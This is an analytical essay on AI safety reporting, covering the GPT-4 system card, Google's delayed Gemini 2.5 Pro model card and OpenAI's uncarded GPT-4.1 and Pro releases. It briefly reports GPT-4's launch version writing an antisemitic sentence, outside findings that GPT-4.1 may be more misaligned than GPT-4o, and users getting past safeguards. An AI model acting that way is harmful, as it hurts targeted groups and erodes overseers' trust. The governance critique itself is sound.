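In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI also discussed its decision to release the model, a step the 2019 proposal had assumed, and included some evidence against the timing. It had asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that competition between developers would lower safety standards and speed up AI development. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce the risk, as would launching with less publicity.

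By then, OpenAI had spent six months on safety work. It described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from real use, but did not explain why these considerations outweighed the forecast. Readers also had no public rule to check the decision against, because OpenAI did not publish the first version of its Preparedness Framework until December 2023. OpenAI therefore reported test results in the card without stating which result would have stopped the release.

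### Before and after the safeguards

Most of the card's examples are pairs of answers to the same prompt. One comes from "GPT-4-early", a version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but with minimal safeguards. The other comes from "GPT-4-launch", which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. Asked where to buy unlicensed guns, the early version named websites and the launch version refused.

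OpenAI warned that it had picked the examples to illustrate particular concerns, so they cannot show how often either version failed. In some examples, the safeguards also failed. When a user asked for an antisemitic sentence that Twitter would not remove, the launch version wrote one that expressed dislike of people who follow Judaism. When asked for a program that calculates attractiveness from gender and race, it said attractiveness was subjective but still offered an algorithm.

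In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2023) claimed that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This relative figure gives little indication of how often GPT-4 still fails, because it would be correct whether the rate had fallen from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%. On hallucinations, the card reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding additions to a text it was supposed to rely on.

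The paired answers are most useful for showing what the safeguards have to hold back. The model may still be able to answer a question it refuses, and someone who gets past the safeguards may receive something close to the early version's reply. OpenAI similarly called its measures limited and, in some cases, brittle. It ran its last round of internal attacks on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

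### What remained of the 2019 template

The table compares the nine sections of the original proposal with the GPT-4 card and, where noted, the technical report published with it.

| 2019 section | In the GPT-4 documents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, end of training and general type of model; no size |
| Intended use | No separate section; bans on some uses, such as high-risk government decisions and legal or health advice |
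| Factors | Some discussion of language and demographic groups, without a systematic list |
| Metrics | How often the model produces unwanted content, judged by classifiers and people |
| Evaluation data | Internal prompts and real answers that users had flagged as false |
| Training data | Public data, such as text from the internet, and licensed data |
| Quantitative analyses | Comparisons between versions of the model; scores by language in the technical report |
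| Ethical considerations | Expanded into most of the document |
| Caveats and recommendations | Kept, with advice to developers and calls for further research |

The largest loss was the test results by demographic group, since reporting them had been the main purpose of the original model card. OpenAI did discuss bias, with examples such as some versions of GPT-4 hedging when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. But such examples cannot show which groups the model works badly for, or by how much. OpenAI wrote that anyone using GPT-4 in decisions about jobs or resources should carefully evaluate its performance across groups, which left much of that testing to its customers.

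The technical report contains the closest thing to a disaggregated evaluation. OpenAI translated a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects into 26 languages and published a score for each language. GPT-4 answered 85.5% of the questions correctly in English, 84.1% in Italian and 62.0% in Telugu. OpenAI used machine translation, so some of the gap may come from bad translations. Even so, a Telugu speaker could learn more from these scores than from the card's general statement that performance was lower for speakers of some languages.

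Results by group returned to system cards in October 2023, when OpenAI's DALL·E 3 card reported that the people in early test images tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI said it had changed how ChatGPT rewrites users' prompts to make the people in the images more varied. It left out tests for self-replication because an image generator did not meaningfully change that risk. The format had become flexible enough for OpenAI to choose which risks to cover for each product, which is sensible, but it means readers have no fixed list they can use to spot omissions.

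### What OpenAI withheld

The 2019 card for GPT-2 gave the number of parameters in every released version. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

One chart shows how carefully it kept to this policy. OpenAI wanted to demonstrate that it could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, and it used the formula

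*L(C) = aCᵇ + c*

Here *C* is the amount of computation used in training, *L* is the model's error when it predicts the next piece of text, and *c* is the part of that error that more computation cannot remove. OpenAI estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from models that had used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the resulting curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately. But OpenAI scaled the graph's horizontal axis so that GPT-4's computation equals 1, so readers can see that the prediction worked without learning how much computation GPT-4 used.

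Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained on launch day that GPT-4's 98-page report disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. On this view, a safety report without training details is not transparent, because outsiders lack the facts they need to check the developer's claims.

The technical report itself gives the critics a good argument. A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. OpenAI checked for such overlaps and found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had entered the training data by accident, so it left that test out of its results. It also disclosed that it had deliberately included part of the training set for GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics. Only OpenAI could make these disclosures, because outside researchers could not search the data for overlaps. Sidhpurwala and colleagues add that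 companies buying a model need to know where its data came from to judge whether they may lawfully use the model and what biases to expect.

In OpenAI's defence, Mitchell and colleagues had explicitly allowed developers to keep proprietary methods and training data private. Knowing the number of parameters or the websites used in training also would not have answered the card's most urgent questions, such as whether GPT-4 could carry out a phishing attack. OpenAI had to run tests to find out. It also promised to show further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

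The exception in the 2019 proposal was narrower than OpenAI's use of it. Where full detail was impossible, Mitchell and colleagues still asked for a minimum, such as how the training data was distributed across the relevant groups. OpenAI could probably have published a rough breakdown by language or type of source without helping anyone build a dangerous model. The safety argument is stronger for training methods, which a less careful developer could copy. OpenAI cited both safety and competition for the whole list, so readers could not tell which reason applied to which omission. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that week that competition was the more pressing reason, although he expected safety to become more important.

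### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Google and Meta had attached short model cards to their research papers on the language models PaLM and OPT-175B in spring 2022. Within about four months of GPT-4's release, Google, Anthropic and Meta had all published longer accounts of their main models. Google published a report of about 90 pages on PaLM 2 in May 2023, with a model card in an appendix, and also withheld the model's size. Anthropic published a model card of fewer than 20 pages for Claude 2 on 11 July. A week later, Meta released Llama 2 with a 77-page paper that had a long safety chapter and a model card at the end. Llama 2's size was public because anyone could download its parameters, but Meta did not list the sources of its training data.

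All three documents appeared before 21 July 2023, when the companies pledged at the White House to publish reports on their significant new models. The pledge therefore put in writing a practice that the leading American developers had already begun, although they may have expected it while preparing their releases.

The contents of the documents became more alike over the following year. In March 2024, Anthropic published a 42-page model card for Claude 3 that included tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous replication, and measured the results against its own safety framework. The card had most of the elements of a current system card, but Anthropic did not adopt that name until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Google continued to call its documents model cards. Its *Explore a model card*, which outlines what they usually contain, lists the results of safety evaluations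 under the same heading as ordinary performance.

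## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a safety report that came after the release

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a safety report, although it had already promised governments that it would report on its most capable models. Breaking the promises carried no legal penalty, but their exact wording became important because Google insisted that it had kept them.

### Three sets of promises

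In July 2023, Google and six other developers agreed to eight commitments at the White House, the sixth of which was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the limitations that affect how people should use the model, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company could hold back findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

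"Within scope" meant models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. On a strict reading, a developer did not have to publish a report if its new model was slightly less powerful than a rival's. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed this definition in September 2023, when eight more companies joined. From then on, the commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

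The G7 governments followed in October 2023 with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Action 3 calls for organisations to publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases" and to keep the reports up to date. The suggested contents resemble the White House list, with risks to human rights added.

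The G7 describes its code as voluntary guidance, so breaking it is weaker ground for an accusation than breaking a signed pledge. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) counts Google among the companies that committed to follow the code, but Wang and colleagues observe that companies did not sign it as they signed some national commitments.

The third set dates from May 2024, when 16 organisations accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Google signed, as did xAI. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House language about publicly reporting capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. It also contains eight numbered commitments, three of which came up repeatedly in the dispute over Gemini:

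- **Commitment I:** assess a model's risks before deploying it, and consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- **Commitment VII:** be open with the public about how the company carries out its risk assessments and related duties.
- **Commitment VIII:** explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks.

| | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
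|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At first, those beyond the industry frontier; from September 2023, those beyond the company's own best | New significant releases of the most advanced systems | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| What to publish | Safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks, results of adversarial testing | Much the same, plus risks to human rights | Capabilities, limitations and uses; how the company handles risk; the role of outsiders |
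| Exceptions | Dangerous-capability results that are unsafe to publish | None specific to these reports; effort in proportion to risk | Details that would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |
| Deadline for a report on a model | None | None | None |

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025, but the text set no similar deadline for reports on individual models.

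### Google's record before 2025

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each yes, which had to be supported by its own public documents. Two researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53.3%. Google came third with 23 of 30 points (76.7%), behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%).

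Seven of the questions concern public reporting. All 16 companies had reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and all but Apple had listed inappropriate uses. OpenAI had the highest total, but even it earned no point for reporting limitations or appropriate uses. A list of capabilities also serves as advertising, and a list of forbidden uses takes little effort to write, so neither is much evidence that a company is willing to publish bad news.

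Google therefore entered 2025 with a fairly good record. It was one of two companies to earn the point for empowering trust and safety teams, partly because it had made their assessments a step in preparing a launch. But the study scored whether a company had published something by 31 December 2024, not how soon after a release it did so, so a developer that published every report three weeks late could still have earned full marks for reporting.

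Wang and colleagues also criticised the promises themselves. They wanted future commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggested that companies publish an account of their actions six months after signing. The White House had created no way to monitor compliance, but journalists did some of that monitoring. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review after the first year, described adherence as "patchy". For the G7 code, companies can report on themselves through an OECD questionnaire, which is also voluntary. It takes three to four hours to complete and includes a section on transparency reporting.

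### From launch to first card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Anyone could use it for free from that day, according to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI. Google published no information about safety tests at the time. Within days it extended the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

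When Fortune asked about the missing report, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release, with "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". The spokesperson said a report with more safety information was "forthcoming".

The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental. She said Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the production launch. Google would publish the card at that launch, she said, and had already run the safety tests.

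Google had still not published a card a week after the first statement, when Nolan and Kahn published their article. They had also asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had tested the model, and it had not answered. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, told them that the failures were particularly disappointing because the companies had volunteered to produce these reports. If developers kept failing to deliver them, he said, lawmakers would have to write requirements that companies could not avoid. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the launch with cars and planes, which manufacturers must check for safety before selling.

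Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then it was calling the model a "preview". Fortune reported that the card was six pages long, while TIME reported eight. They may have seen different versions, because Google replaced the file at the same web address as it revised the card, and PauseAI's timeline links to archived copies from 17 April and 2 May. Either way, the card was much shorter than OpenAI's GPT-4 card from two years earlier, which filled more than fifty pages.

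The report was also thin. TIME found only a brief section on safety tests. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) described the model's training data as a large and diverse collection of public web documents, code, images, audio and video, and linked to individual pages of the company's report on Gemini 1.5, an earlier generation. Such links avoid repetition, but test results for an older model can't show how dangerous a more capable one is. Bankston objected that important results were missing, such as details of red-teaming for help with biological weapons.

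### The April revision and the technical report

On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included specific evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking but had not reached a dangerous level. The White House commitments asked for this kind of finding, and it was the most useful information for anyone worried about the launch. Until then, outsiders could not know that Google's tests had found, or would find, a marked rise in hacking ability.

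The revised card mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. It was also current only briefly, since Google's next version of the model has the date 6 May in its name, eight days after the revised card appeared. Late reports soon become less useful when developers update their models every few weeks, because customers may have moved to a new version by the time they can read about the old one.

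When Google published the first card, it told Fortune that a more detailed technical report would follow once the final version of the model family was fully available. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the public first got access. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers four models from the 2.0 and 2.5 generations. In its opening pages, Google calls 2.5 Pro its most capable model so far and describes the 2.5 family's safety metrics as "robust". PauseAI complained that none of the technical reports published between April and June named the outside testers or disclosed whether any government had taken part.

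### The parliamentarians' letter

The dispute returned to the news on 29 August 2025, when PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. TIME and Fortune reported that 60 parliamentarians signed it, while PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) gives the number as 63. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. About a quarter sat in the House of Commons, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

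The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models, and identify which governments and independent testers had examined each model, and when.

PauseAI volunteers had emailed their own representatives to ask for signatures, so the letter reflects the group's ability to organise as well as concern in Parliament. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that other companies had apparently broken promises too, so the letter doesn't show that Google was the worst offender. He said the group had picked Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Signatories could expect a British-based company with a comparatively strong record to care about their opinion.

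The government's response was milder. In July a member of Parliament had asked in a written question what ministers were doing to make the Seoul signatories honour their commitments. In her published answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) said the government expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements". She added that the AI Security Institute was still discussing safety frameworks with the major developers, but she announced no consequences for companies that fell short.

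### When the UK institute got access

Five months after the launch, a Google spokesperson told TIME, which had asked about the letter, that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing it on 25 March. The spokesperson also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three other outside testers. This answered a question that Fortune had asked Google in April.

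If the institute tests a model after release, it may still find a flaw that the developer can fix, and what it learns can improve the tests for the next model. But the results come too late to influence the decision to release, and anyone who wants to misuse the model can already try. Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, according to Nolan and Kahn.

Developers had been unreliable for some time about giving testers access to models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers agreed to pre-release testing at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. By late April 2024, Politico had reported that three of the four had yet to provide access.

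It is less certain that late access broke the Seoul commitments. Commitment I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. It requires the company only to *consider* outside evaluations, "as appropriate", and the governments it mentions are chiefly the signatories' home governments, meaning those of the countries where they have their headquarters. Google's home government is that of the United States. PauseAI itself claimed only that Google had violated the spirit of this commitment.

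The critics have a stronger case under Commitment VIII, because a company can satisfy it with a single sentence, even one admitting that no outsiders took part. According to PauseAI, Google's first card didn't mention external testing. The second mentioned "third-party external testers" without identifying them. That was arguably an explanation of a sort, but it left out whether governments had been involved, the point on which the commitment is most explicit. When journalists asked Google about this directly, it did not answer. Nothing in its later statement to TIME seems dangerous or commercially sensitive enough to explain five months of silence.

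### What "experimental" described

Google said in its defence that it had tested the model before release, that an experimental release did not yet call for a card, and that fuller documents would come with later stages of the launch. When the first card appeared, a spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". In August, Google said that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It also said that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had gone through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers".

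An experimental release could carry less risk than a full one if it reached only a few trusted users, as DALL·E 2 did at first, because the developer could watch closely for problems and correct them before many people were exposed. Doshi described this kind of limited release, followed by feedback and improvement, but Google had already offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to every free user when she gave that explanation. Fortune noted in April that Google limited some of what users could do with the preview, but limiting a product's features is different from limiting its release to a small, trusted group.

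Google's own documents also show that "Preview" and "Experimental" were labels for the same model. In a footnote to a later edition of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google explains that the model the card had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The card of 16 April therefore described the model that the public had been using since 25 March, and any ability it had to help someone break into a computer system was already available before the card was published.

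Businesses that build on a model labeled "experimental" know that Google may change or withdraw it, and should expect more errors. Google also ran the model on its own computers and could switch it off, which is impossible once a developer has released an open-weight model. These are good reasons to accept less certainty about reliability, but they have little bearing on whether the public should know the results of dangerous-capability tests.

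Google relied on the same label in its August statement, though less obviously. It described the UK institute's checks as part of its "development process", although the institute received the model after the release. That is accurate only if development continues while hundreds of millions of people can use the product. The parliamentarians demanded a definition of deployment to resolve this ambiguity. Without such a definition, a company could keep a model in an experimental phase indefinitely and never be required to publish a report.

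If Google had finished its tests, as it claimed, the missing report was not waiting for results. Bankston suggested to Fortune that the thin first card might mean Google had not completed its safety testing even by mid-April, or that it had adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. The wide rollout in March counts against the policy explanation, at least if free users are the relevant group. The tests may also have been complete, and the document may have taken weeks to write and approve. Google did not publish the dates of its tests, so the public record doesn't show which explanation is right. Including those dates in the card would have been enough to clear the company of the more serious suspicion, that its testing was incomplete.

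### Whether the promises required a report on launch day

Read literally, the three texts give Google a reasonable defence, since none of them requires publication on the day of release. The Seoul text sets a deadline for safety frameworks, which makes the lack of a deadline for model reports more noticeable. A strict launch-day rule would also have a drawback. The people who run the tests often have to write them up too, and a fixed date could lead them to rush the work or leave out a difficult test. A short, predictable delay might produce better reports.

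The sixth commitment itself gives no date for publication, but the introduction to the White House document states that companies have a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes testing the systems and making the results public. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to publish after the product has reached everyone. The sixth commitment also rests on the idea that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. Someone who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March had no model card to consult for three weeks.

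The White House and G7 texts also call for the results of tests that companies run to decide whether a model is fit for release. Those results must exist before the release to inform that decision. A company may need time to edit them, but it should be able to publish a brief summary of the main findings on release day. OpenAI had published a full system card for GPT-4 on the day it launched the model.

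The promises almost certainly applied to this model. Google had advertised it as better than its competitors' models, so the company could hardly deny that the model met even the narrow White House definition of July 2023.

Google did not miss a written deadline, because there wasn't one. But a promise to publish at no particular time would be nearly worthless, since a report could stay "forthcoming" for years. The most sensible reading is that a report should appear at release or very soon after, while readers can still use it. By that standard, Google did poorly in taking 22 days to publish a thin card, and worse in taking 34 days to publish the dangerous-capability results.

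Other companies also drifted from the practice. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro's first card. Nolan judged Meta's card for Llama 4, released the same spring, to be about as short as Google's. If Bicchieri is right about norms, several visible lapses in a few months could have weakened the expectation quickly. In his statement with the letter, Browne similarly warned of a "dangerous race" if leading companies treated their commitments as optional.

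The reaction suggests that AI developers were still expected to publish safety reports. Google excused the missing report by saying that it was on its way and that the release was only experimental, but never claimed that it didn't owe one. Critics rejected these excuses and kept asking questions for five months.

It is harder to tell whether their criticism changed anything. The first card appeared a week after Fortune's article, while the model was still a preview, although Doshi had said that cards came with the production launch. Google may have been responding to the pressure, or it may have planned the date all along. There is clearer evidence that pressure led Google to name the outside testers, because it did so only when TIME asked about the letter.

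### Google's later models

Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025 and published its model card the same day. That month it also published a separate report on the tests required by its Frontier Safety Framework. In the spring, Google had used the label "experimental" to explain a three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published the Gemini 3 Pro card without delay even though it still called that model a preview. This came close in practice to what the parliamentarians had wanted, although publishing one card promptly is not the same as publishing the timeline they had asked for.

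At its 2026 I/O developer conference, Google announced personal AI agents, code generators and search tools, many of which ran on its Gemini 3.5 models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026). When a model reaches the public through several products in the same week, there is hardly a limited-release stage during which the developer could reasonably delay a safety report.

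## GPT-4.1 and the Pro models: which releases need a card

The argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about when its safety report was due, and Google never denied that the model needed one. In the same months, OpenAI's critics asked which releases need a report at all. OpenAI sells newly trained models, tools built on them, and settings that make a model spend more effort on each question. In 2025 and early 2026 it released several of these without their own cards, and its explanation varied with the product.

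### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

In February 2025, OpenAI launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for many minutes and then writes a report. It ran on a version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI published a card for the tool about three weeks after the launch. By doing so it accepted that Deep Research needed a card, so critics could complain only about the delay.

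OpenAI launched the GPT-4.1 family of models on 14 April 2025, at first only through its API, and did not plan to publish a card for it. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), the OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and that it would not get a separate system card. A company that claims an exemption on these grounds implicitly accepts that its frontier models need cards.

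GPT-4.1 did not clearly belong among the lesser models. In OpenAI's testing, it beat GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. OpenAI also said on its launch page that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. Programming and hacking skills overlap, so a model that is better at programming may also be better at hacking. Readers would have known from a card whether OpenAI had checked.

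Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project likewise told TechCrunch that the model's better performance made a safety report more important, because a more sophisticated model can pose greater risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noted that these reports were voluntary, according to the news summary *OpenAI Releases GPT-4.1 Without Safety Report*. Reece (2025), a paying OpenAI customer, said he didn't want to overreact but found the omission "a little concerning", since even an imperfect card provides some transparency.

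The encyclopedia entry *GPT-4.1* reports that Mowshowitz praised the smaller GPT-4.1 mini as a practical model but hated the precedent set by so little safety testing. It also reports that two research teams, one led by Owain Evans of Oxford University and the other at the security company SplxAI, independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o. These findings show that a model can raise new safety questions without being the most capable one available, though they don't show that GPT-4.1 was dangerous. Outsiders had to raise these questions, and they had no card from OpenAI to compare their results with.

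OpenAI had a reasonable defence, because its White House and Seoul commitments covered only the most powerful models, and a model that is better than GPT-4o at programming may not be one of them. There is also a practical case for exempting minor releases, since fully testing each one would take staff away from the models most likely to cause serious harm.

### OpenAI's answer and the Safety Evaluations Hub

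A month later, GPT-4.1 reached a much larger audience. TechCrunch (2025) reported that OpenAI was adding it to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and adding GPT-4.1 mini for both free and paying users, replacing an older small model. OpenAI had based the exemption on what the model could do, so by its reasoning a larger audience did not change whether the model needed a card.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, then gave a fuller explanation than Amdo's. He said that GPT-4.1 added no new modality (such as images or sound) or way of interacting with a model, and was no more intelligent than o3. He said its safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model.

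The comparison with o3 makes sense for the most serious risks, because someone looking for help with a weapon would presumably choose the stronger model. But OpenAI released o3 and its card two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could have made the comparison when GPT-4.1 launched. The comparison also matters less for everyday failures, because a weaker model may refuse fewer harmful requests or be easier to manipulate than a stronger one.

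OpenAI also promised to publish its internal safety results more often and launched a Safety Evaluations Hub for them, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The hub is a web page with scores for several models on tests for problems such as harmful content, jailbreaks and hallucinations. OpenAI can update it when a model changes, and readers can compare models without opening several documents.

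This met part of the criticism. A page of scores can show how GPT-4.1 performs compared with GPT-4o, but it cannot replace a card's explanation of which dangers the developer considered, what outside testers found and why the developer judged the release acceptable.

### More computation for the same model

The later disputes concerned OpenAI's "Pro" models, which it sells to customers who want the best possible answer and will wait or pay more for it. These models depend on *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses to answer a question rather than during training. A developer can increase it without changing the model's parameters. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or it can attempt a question several times in parallel, and a program or another model then combines the attempts or picks the best one.

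Suppose that each attempt has a probability *p* of being correct and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts is correct is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a model is right 30% of the time, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. But the user benefits only if the system can identify that answer, because picking one of the eight at random is still right only 30% of the time.

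The gain therefore depends on how easily the system can check an answer. A program can test a software attack by running it, but usually nobody can tell from the text alone whether a laboratory procedure will succeed. Attempts by the same model also tend to share mistakes, so the real gain is smaller than the formula predicts.

### Can the ordinary model stand in for Pro?

OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 without a separate card. It referred users to the o3 card for safety details because both products used the same underlying model. It made the same argument more generally in the GPT-5 card that August. The Pro setting was the ordinary reasoning model with parallel test-time compute, so OpenAI treated results for the ordinary model as "strong proxies" and did not repeat most of the tests.

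There are good reasons for a Pro model to rely on the ordinary model's card. The two have the same parameters, and so the same stored knowledge and the same training to refuse harmful requests. A determined user can also approximate the Pro setting by asking the ordinary model a question many times and having a model choose the best reply. If the ordinary model is safe to release, it should be safe against that kind of use too.

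Some of OpenAI's tests of the ordinary model already allow for repeated attempts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running each hacking exercise 16 times and scoring the model on success within 12 attempts. Those repeated attempts already give the model some of the benefit of a Pro setting.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected to how the company treated o3-pro. He argued that the term is "system card" because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should have said so. Mowshowitz asked for o3-pro's scores on the same charts as o3's, since the results had presumably changed.

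Brundage thinks risk depends on everything a user can reach, meaning the parameters, the computation, the tools and the filters. This could matter even for refusals. For example, if a model wrote a harmful answer once in every 100 attempts, ten independent attempts would include at least one harmful answer about 10% of the time. A system that picked the safest of the ten would almost never show the user a harmful answer, while one that picked the most detailed might often do so. Tests of single answers cannot show which of these happens.

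The GPT-5 card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI measured the Pro setting separately on biology tests, because parallel computation could raise some scores and the ordinary model was already near the High threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. This supports OpenAI's claim that it considered where the proxy might fail and ran extra tests there. It also supports the critics, because OpenAI accepted that the same parameters could produce different results in a domain where the difference mattered. The proxy is weakest near a threshold, where a few extra points could change the safeguards a model needs.

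### GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI said less about two later Pro models. The GPT-5.2 card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (11 December 2025), names GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking in its introduction but not GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released the same day. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro with a card for Thinking alone. It could hardly have exempted Pro on the grounds it gave for GPT-4.1, because its *Model Release Notes* call GPT-5.4 a "single frontier model".

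Two safety researchers meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Thinking, but accidentally ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro and spent $6,000 on computation. The scores were noticeably higher than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3% without tools, close to what Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 scored with tools. When the researchers looked for safety results from OpenAI to compare with their own, they found none for Pro.

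In an online post that March, they argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and that OpenAI had released it without publishing any safety tests. They thought it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic danger, largely because OpenAI's filters also protected the Pro version. They worried about the precedent and about losing information on how quickly dangerous capabilities were improving.

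The researchers had also presented the gap as new, but readers soon pointed out that it dated back at least to o3-pro, that other people had criticised it then, and that OpenAI had explained its reasoning in the GPT-5 card. The researchers added a correction to the top of the post. They accepted that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra computation around it, which made "released without any safety evals" too strong if the proxy argument was right. But they still recommended that a small team at an existing organisation test important models soon after release, because outsiders could not check whether the Thinking model was a good proxy for GPT-5.4 Pro.

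The researchers had assumed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would publish a card with each of their strongest models, and they wrote that they could no longer rely on this. Although they worked in the field, they took nine months after o3-pro to notice the exception, whereas the lack of a card for GPT-4.1 was obvious within a day. When GPT-5.4 Pro launched, a card with almost the same name appeared that day, and only a careful reader would notice that it covered a different product. Such partial coverage is harder to criticise than a missing report, so it is less likely to harm the developer.

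### Three tests of scope

Behind these disputes are three different ideas of what should require a card:

- **New model:** the developer has trained new parameters.
- **New capability:** the release can do something important that earlier releases could not, or does it substantially better.
- **New system:** the developer has changed the tools, computation or access around a model in a way that could affect its risks.

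| Release | New model? | New capability? | New system? | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | Yes, a version of o3 | Yes, long web research | Yes | Its own card, about three weeks late |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | Better coding than GPT-4o; not beyond o3, according to OpenAI | No | No card; some scores in the hub |
| o3-pro | No | Probably, but no separate safety results | Yes, more computation | A reference to the o3 card |
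| GPT-5 Pro setting | No | Possible on some tests, according to OpenAI | Yes, parallel computation | A passage in the GPT-5 card and separate biology tests |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Apparently not | Probably, judging by the outside biology test | Yes, more computation | A card for Instant and Thinking |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Apparently not | Probably, judging by performance scores | Yes, more computation | A card for Thinking |

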